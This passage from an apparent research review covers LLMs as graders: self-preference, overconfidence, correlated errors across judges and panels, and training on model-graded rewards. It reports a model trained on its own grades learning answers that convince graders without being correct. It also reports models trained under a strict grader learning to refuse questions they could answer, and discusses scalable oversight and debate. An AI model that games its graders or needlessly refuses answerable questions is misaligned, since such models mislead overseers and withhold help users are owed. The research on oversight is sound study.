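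The phrase count is also a crude measure, because a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same error, or correct itself without using any of the listed phrases. With only four families, anything else that sets Qwen3 and DeepSeek apart from the older models could explain the pattern. A better test would be to run one model with and without extended reasoning and have the same grader check both sets of solutions.

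Post-training improved the same models' grading of other families' solutions, especially for Qwen3. This is evidence that post-training does not make models worse graders in general.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

In every setting, including self-checking, gains were larger on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), Sudoku, and 3SAT, a puzzle in which one assigns "true" or "false" to variables so that a list of conditions holds.

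Logic puzzles are easier to check than to solve. A 3SAT puzzle with eight variables has 256 possible assignments, and a solver may have to try many of them. A grader only has to insert the proposed values and check each condition, and these puzzles had at most eight conditions. Likewise, anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, without knowing how to fill in the grid. Checking the product of two small matrices, however, means redoing most of the calculation.

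Questions of fact do not offer this advantage, for the same reason that models struggle to detect their own hallucinations. Gains were therefore smaller on general knowledge, common sense and graduate-level science.

### What graders miss on hard problems

A problem's difficulty affects graders differently than the solver's strength does. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often their 15 models solved a problem, with 64 attempts per model. As problems became harder, graders accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend.

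Case studies suggested that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A grader whose own answer is wrong will then reject a correct solution because the two differ. In a larger sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solving in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The rest had no detected mistake of this kind, so re-solving is a major cause of these rejections but probably not the only one.

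*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. It assumes that a grader without an answer key has no source of truth except its own ability to solve the question. In the simplest version, the grader solves the question correctly with probability c and accepts any answer that matches its own. If its errors spread evenly over the wrong options of a question with k options, then:

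share of correct answers accepted = c

false positive rate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

On a four-option question that the grader solves 90% of the time, it accepts 90% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. On a question that it solves 30% of the time, it accepts 30% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones. Difficulty therefore changes the acceptance rate much more for correct answers than for wrong ones, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues observed.

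The same reasoning explains how a grader can do worse than chance. On hard reasoning problems with three options, some graders scored below 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A grader that always picks one of the two wrong options rejects every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, those that differ from its own. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 0.25.

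Re-solving the problem can't fully explain how graders check solutions, however. Mathematics problems have almost unlimited possible wrong answers, so a grader that compared answers would rarely accept an error by coincidence. Yet Qwen2.5 72B accepted 83% of Qwen3 32B's wrong solutions. Either the two models tend to make the same mistakes, or the grader follows the solution's argument and accepts it despite the error.

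A better solver is not always a better grader. On problems of medium difficulty, graders' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, it levelled off at about 0.65. This follows partly from the definition of difficulty, because none of these models can be a very competent grader on problems that they rarely solve.

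Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models with extended reasoning as graders. These models caught errors more often on easier problems, which the other graders did not do consistently. Reasoning graders therefore accept more incorrect solutions and reject more correct ones when problems are harder. They still missed more errors by strong solvers than by weak ones.

### Grading questions that the grader cannot answer

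Average difficulty is only a rough guide to whether a particular grader can answer a particular question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether each grader had answered each question correctly. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with full answers, and another 40 on mathematics and reasoning came from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and human annotators marked the 1,200 responses. Five of these models then graded the same responses.

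The measure of agreement with the annotators was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In one test, GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect response, using its own answer to the question as a reference. Kappa was 0.86 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly.

Giving the grader a correct reference answer written by a person removed most of this gap. In the study's first version, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had failed was 0.28 without a reference and 0.80 with a human one. A small grader such as Qwen2.5 7B could do better with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one.

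The reference's correctness mattered more than who had written it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed, 0.46 without a reference, and 0.21 with a reference altered to be wrong. Existing references also need checking, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

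Newer work finds the same dependence on reference answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two graders with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell right from wrong answers about solar-cell materials without the answer key. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 specialised decision models on JudgeBench. With a reference answer, 11 of them were right 90% to 93% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

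References help only when a question has a single correct answer. On a test of following precise instructions, where many responses can be right, one of these decision models was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

### Confidence that hardly follows difficulty

Models become less confident on harder questions, but by far too little to stay well calibrated. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table averages their results over the three subjects, using the confidence the models stated with each answer. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and their sum, which is again an upper limit on average confidence.

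| Level | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.82, 0.12, 0.94 | 0.72, 0.17, 0.89 | 0.66, 0.25, 0.91 |
| College | 0.74, 0.20, 0.94 | 0.66, 0.21, 0.88 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.90 |
| Expert | 0.49, 0.37, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.83 | 0.36, 0.49, 0.85 |

Between high-school and expert level, accuracy fell by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the sum fell by 5 to 8. If the sum is close to average confidence, confidence fell about a fifth as much as accuracy.

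Xu and colleagues compared this with an experiment on people by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008). People also overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, but their estimates follow difficulty more closely than the models' do. The comparison is approximate because the models and the people took different tests, since the original questions were not available.

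Weak sensitivity to difficulty is enough to produce overconfidence on hard tasks. Suppose a model's average confidence follows this invented rule:

confidence = 0.75 + 0.2 × accuracy

When the model's accuracy is 0.9, its confidence is 0.93, which is nearly right. When accuracy falls to 0.4, confidence falls only to 0.83, which is 0.43 too high. Above an accuracy of about 0.94, the model becomes slightly underconfident. Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence on the easiest tasks.

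On hard questions, both the grader's own answers and other models' answers are wrong more often. If the grader's confidence in them barely changes, it will be overconfident in both. Its verdicts also become less accurate on hard questions, so it will be overconfident in those too if its confidence in them barely changes. Most of the judges that Tian and colleagues tested showed this pattern.

#### Asking for confidence before the answer

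Asking for confidence separately from the answers reduced overconfidence. Xu and colleagues showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, and they asked for the answers in a separate prompt. They tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. When it gave its confidence together with the answer, its confidence averaged 87% and its accuracy was 31%. With the separate prompt, it predicted 25% and scored 36%, and ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

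The improvement doesn't seem to come from estimating a score for ten questions at once. When GPT-4o answered the ten questions first and then estimated its score, it still predicted 78% and scored 36%. Having just produced the answers seems to have raised its confidence, much as a visible earlier answer did in the experiments on latitude.

The method made models underconfident on some easy subjects. In college biology, for example, it raised Llama 3 70B's ECE from 0.01 to 0.17. It also can't replace a grader, because it estimates how many questions a model will get right, not which answers are wrong.

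### Own and others' answers as tasks get harder

Hard tasks make graders overconfident in general. They may also widen the gap between how a grader judges its own answers and how it judges other models' answers, because a grader that can't check an answer has to rely more on its own beliefs. Krumdick and colleagues found some support for this in the first version of their study. Graders accepted more of their own wrong responses than of other models' wrong responses. This difference was largest when they had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves, and a human reference reduced it.

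Such a difference can arise without any favouritism. All of a grader's own wrong answers are to questions that it failed, but some of the other models' wrong answers are to questions that it can answer. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of wrong answers to questions it failed and 20% of wrong answers to questions it can answer, whoever wrote them. The gap then depends on how many of the other models' errors fall on questions that the grader also failed:

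| Test | Others' errors on questions the grader failed | Own errors accepted | Others' errors accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Hard | 80% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

On this account, the gap narrows on hard tests because the grader lacks the knowledge to catch errors in any model's answers. Lu and colleagues' results across tasks are consistent with this. Checking by other families produced larger gains on tasks that the solvers found easier, while self-checking produced similarly small gains at every level of difficulty, so the advantage of an outside grader was smaller on harder tasks. But this trend comes from only nine tasks, which differ in kind as well as difficulty, and AIME did not fit it.

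The gap could still widen on hard questions where a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. A grader that re-solves each question will reject many of its own wrong guesses but approve an error it repeats, and a model from another family may not share that error. Whether difficulty widens the gap would then depend on whether the hard questions lead the model to guess or to repeat an error.

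In experiments by Moore and Healy, people overestimated others' scores on hard tests even more than their own. Moore and Healy attribute this to people knowing less about others' performance and so relying more on a general expectation. This effect should be weak in models, which seem to have little more information about their own correctness than about other models'. Xu and colleagues asked models to estimate "others'" scores, but the others were roles that the model itself played. The model was more confident when posing as an expert and less confident when posing as a layman, with little change in accuracy.

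Direct evidence about confidence is scarce. In a small comparison of coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues found no sign that models were worse calibrated on their own patches, but they tested only one level of difficulty. To measure how the calibration gap changes with difficulty, one would need a grader's confidence in its own answers and in those of an equally strong model from another family, at several levels of difficulty. At each level, both models would need to have the same share of correct answers.

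## Graders that share the errors of the models they grade

A developer who doesn't trust a model to grade itself can use a different model, but the second model will catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Models from different companies make many of the same errors because their training texts overlap and contain the same misconceptions, and because their developers use similar methods of further training. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that two models may agree because both were trained on a benchmark's questions. Agreement alone therefore can't show that two models reached an answer independently.

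*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement would occur between any two careful readers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes.

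Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Models with different brand names may also have related origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

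Accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, chance agreement is:

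a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to choose the same wrong option. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33.3% by chance, so the same 90% agreement gives a similarity of 0.85.

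This is a simplified version. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options, so two nearly undecided models don't count as complete opposites when their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and it rose more steeply for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so the trend probably has little to do with stronger models failing mainly on hard questions.

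### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity affects grading. They gave 39 models the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

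Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, since the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B.

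The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges read free-text answers. When five judges marked the free-text answers against the answer key, the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well for their multiple-choice scores. Some of the extra credit the Qwen judge gave the smaller Qwen model may therefore have been justified. This difference between the two formats is less likely to explain the same pattern in the Llama and Mistral judges. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Showing a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making the model worse.

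### Overstated and understated accuracy

A grader can give higher scores to similar models because it shares their errors, even if it has no preference for them. Suppose a grader and an answerer would both name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The grader marks the answerer's "Sydney" correct, so the answerer's measured accuracy is too high. Now suppose the answerer correctly names Ankara as the capital of Turkey, but the grader would have named Istanbul. The grader marks "Ankara" wrong, and the answerer loses a mark it deserved.

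If the grader accepts exactly those answers that match its own, these two kinds of question determine its error in measuring accuracy:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − share that only the answerer gets right

In the following invented example, the grader is right on 80 of 100 questions. In both columns, the two models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

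| Questions | Weaker answerer | Stronger answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the grader right | 25 | 5 |
| Only the answerer right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy | 64% | 78% |

The weaker model gains four points and the stronger one loses twelve, so a true difference of 30 points looks like 14. When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a grader, the graders likewise overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger models.

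In their test, the grader's own multiple-choice answers served as the answer key, so the grader never read the other model's reasoning. A grader that does read it may recognise that its own answer was wrong, or accept an error it would not have made itself. Zhou and colleagues found that graders accept more of the wrong solutions when a strong model wrote them. Most of the judges that Goel and colleagues tested marked too many wrong free-text answers as correct, and Qwen2.5 72B did so mainly for stronger models. Graders may therefore underrate strong models mainly when they compare final answers, and overrate them when they read the reasoning.

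### How many votes a panel contains

Some developers use a panel of graders and take the majority verdict, hoping that the other models will outvote one that makes an error. How well this works depends on how much the graders' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

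The effective number of votes expresses the overlap as a number of independent judges. Record each judge's error as 1 or 0, and let v be the variance of these values. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of r, the mean error of n judges has a variance of:

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent judges, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

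The average correlation in the panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this equivalent number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires labelled examples.

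Some of the 51 shared errors are debatable. Thirty-six of them were among the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. The panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

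Using judges from different model families helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

#### Vote shares as confidence

A panel's vote share can serve as its confidence in a verdict. Kohli's results show how well calibrated that confidence would be. These are the five most common splits that involve at most two labels:

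| Votes | Items | Vote share | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 100% | 91% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 89% | 79% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 78% | 63% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 67% | 65% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 56% | 47% |

The vote share is overconfident at every level, by about nine percentage points on average. Treating the votes as independent evidence would be a much worse mistake. Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts from independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, but the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

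Averaging stated probabilities may have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions.

#### Newer judges and mixed panels

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim ran a similar test with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The table shows results for four panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three-judge panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the six-judge panel adds three Gemini models.

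| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The leading models made fewer errors, but shared more of them. Their errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among the three Gemini models (0.40). Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes and raised the majority's accuracy by 1.5 points.

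The three leading models still had the most accurate majority, although they had the fewest effective votes. The formula measures how far averaging reduces random variation in the panel's error rate, but it doesn't measure how accurate the judges are. A panel with few effective votes can also be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test on labels for online products, 21 combinations of model and prompt had only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel did better than any single judge.

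Pairwise correlations also can't determine how often every model fails at once, which matters because a vote can't produce the right answer if every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the same 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%.

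A majority vote can also be wrong when some of the models answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

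### How often two graders can be wrong together

The risk that two graders accept the same error depends on how often each grader is wrong and how correlated their errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) separated these two factors in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims from five datasets were true. They defined false agreement as two models both accepting a false claim.

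Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and r the correlation between their errors. Then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one grader accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%, so half of the better grader's errors cause no disagreement and go unnoticed.

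The error rates also set limits on false agreement, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit is the better grader's error rate, 5% in the example, because the two graders can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. The lower limit is usually zero, and rises above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%. For instance, if one grader accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, their errors must overlap on at least 30% of those claims.

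#### A minimum that needs no answer key

Calculating these limits requires labelled claims, but Gorbett and colleagues also derive a minimum that can be calculated without labels. They pair each claim with an opposite so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and its opposite is that 61 is larger. If both graders accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true.

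Suppose two graders judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, and these contradictions prove that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so the check misses their shared error because their consistent verdicts look just like agreement on the truth. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check found between 30% and 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset.

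#### Better accuracy without more independence

The team then tested whether a model's activations could be used to detect errors that its answers don't reveal. They trained a probe on each model's activations to distinguish true claims from false ones, and compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no probabilities. They set the thresholds so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, which made the comparison fair.

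| Source of the verdicts | Overlap expected from independent errors | Extra overlap from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes on activations | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

False agreement fell by 4.2 percentage points, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25). The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without any training on the task.

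Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by testing a pair of graders on labelled examples than by checking whether they belong to different families.

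Lu and colleagues found larger gains when models from other families checked a model's solutions, but this may not conflict with these results. Their graders read text written by the model they were checking, and they accepted more errors in solutions similar to their own. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, which removes this effect. They note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text, but they did not test this. They also turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it.

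Confidence still helped to find shared errors. The team took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less certain probe. This ranking separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for the type of probe with which it worked best. The more accurate probe's confidence alone did slightly better, so adding the second model's confidence didn't help.

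### Why shared errors narrow the gap with self-grading

A grader that accepts whatever matches its own belief approves another model's errors only when it makes the same ones:

share of another model's errors accepted = share that the grader also gets wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of its own errors. If it also gets 50% of the questions another model failed wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as that model on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of that model's errors. For a more similar model, the shares might be 80% and 90%, and the grader would accept 72%. The gap between how often it accepts its own errors and how often it accepts the other model's shrinks from 50 percentage points to 8, although the grader is no better at judging its own answers.

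The same thing happens to calibration. Suppose each model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the grader accepts 65 of the right answers from each model, always with 90% confidence. The table uses the acceptance rates above, rounded to whole answers.

| Answers graded | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own | 24 of 30 | 73% | 17 points |
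| A less similar model's | 9 of 30 | 88% | 2 points |
| A more similar model's | 22 of 30 | 75% | 15 points |

A comparison of only the first and last rows would show that the grader judges itself almost as fairly as it judges other models, but only because it is badly overconfident in both cases. Roytburg and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their graders supported other models' wrong answers nearly as much as their own wrong answers.

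Shared errors also affect studies that use other models as the standard, as Ansari and colleagues did in their medical rankings. If all eight models mistook the same ineffective treatment for an effective one, they would all give a high rank to an answer that recommended it, and the model that wrote it would appear to have no self-preference.

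## Training, debate and layered oversight that rely on model graders

A single wrong verdict usually affects one answer, but it can do more harm when a developer trains a model on a grader's verdicts or uses each model in a chain to check whether the next is trustworthy. Several proposals for scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, depend on graders in these ways. These proposals use graders where no answer key exists, so a developer may not notice that a grader is overconfident until its errors have spread.

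### Confidence over rounds of self-revision

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how calibration changes when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers. They tested Llama 2 7B and a Llama model of similar size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. In each round, the model wrote feedback on its answer to an MMLU question and then revised the answer. The researchers measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities.

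ECE tended to rise over the rounds, and the models' high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. For Llama 2, part of the rise reflects a fall in accuracy with the plainest prompts. The R1-trained model's accuracy recovered after an initial dip, but its confident answers still became less reliable. Each new prompt also contained the model's previous answer, and in the latitude experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, a visible earlier answer was enough to raise confidence.

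The team then added a correction that rescales the probabilities, and applied it before the first round, after every round, or once after the last round. Correcting once at the end gave the lowest ECE. The other two schedules left ECE high, and for Llama 2 it was higher than with no correction. The paper's abstract recommends correcting after every round, but its results and conclusion favour correcting once at the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence, so a correction fitted to earlier answers no longer fits the later ones.

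These experiments did not change the models' weights between rounds. Training a model on its own grades can have a larger effect, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts.

### Training a model on its own grades

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model on those judgments, making accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left no room for reasoning.

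On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the grader's leniency did not change, so the inflation came from the grader, not the training method.

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy depends on both kinds of grading error:

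pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy, so it is small for a model that is usually right. When the same model could reason step by step, it started with an accuracy of 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails, where developers also have the most reason to want further training.

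A grader from another model family gave only partial protection. Zhou had other models grade the answers but did not use their verdicts for training. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each model accepted.

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
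| Three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

False positives rose most for the Qwen graders, although Gemma's had less room to rise. The model had learned to make errors that convinced graders in general, and especially graders from its own family. Even the strictest rule, which required graders from all three families to agree, accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Changing the grading procedure helped far more than changing the grader. Zhou first told the grader to solve each problem again before judging the proposed answer, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own final answer before using the proposed one. If a grader solves each problem independently, its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here, so the 72% rate means that the proposed answers were influencing the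 grader's solutions.

The conditions favoured this remedy. The grader could solve about 93% of the problems that the model under training got wrong, because only the grader could reason before answering. On problems the grader cannot solve, the same procedure would reject many correct answers.

### Training a model on another model's grades

Overconfidence can also make a grader hard to use as a reward when the grader is a separate model from the one being trained. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The study covered 814 training runs, with graders from several developers.

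One grader, Qwen3.5 9B, gave most answers a high probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold, which had to be above 0.98 for the grader to accept only 35% of the answers. The grader gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that correct answer.

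That strictness also led Llama to refuse questions it could answer. Llama correctly answered twelve of the 750 training questions that were about capitals of former states, and the grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

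The next table shows Llama's scores on one of the question sets after training with different graders. The score is 100 if every answer is right, and "I don't know" earns 50.

| Grader used in training | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Llama's own most common answer | 82.9 | 11% |
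| Qwen3.5 9B, threshold of 0.5 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient set of the grader's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Its overall rate of "I don't know" was between 6% and 8% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the loss.

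Replacing one grader with a panel didn't help. A majority vote of five graders still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals. The Qwen grader did the most damage to both the Llama and Qwen models, so the problem was not favouritism within a model family.

Individual wrong verdicts spread much less. On the training questions, a grader rewarded wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points. In Zhou's result, by contrast, errors on new problems became more acceptable. The results probably differ because a model can carry over a style of answer, but not a wrong fact about one question. Yue and Vance also found that style carries over. Models trained by graders that rewarded long answers gave long answers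 to new questions.

A model's own uncertainty worked well as a substitute for a grader. Yue and Vance sampled each untrained model repeatedly, then rewarded it for giving its most common answer, or for abstaining when its samples disagreed. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key. The method relies on consistent answers being mostly right. When at least 20 of 32 samples agreed on an answer, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by six to one. In Ding's tests on hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong about half the time when most of its samples agreed, so this reward would have reinforced many errors there.

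### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack. A debater's confidence could also be useful, for example in deciding when the debater should concede or when a case needs more scrutiny.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, tested that confidence in 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models debated six policy motions in three rounds. After each speech, the model giving it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

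Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must average 50%. If their average confidence is higher than that, they are overconfident on average, whoever wins and however good the judge is. The models' average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 23 points too high, and it rose to 83.3% by the end.

| Opponent | Average after opening | Average after closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
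|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| The same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same model, with the chance given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

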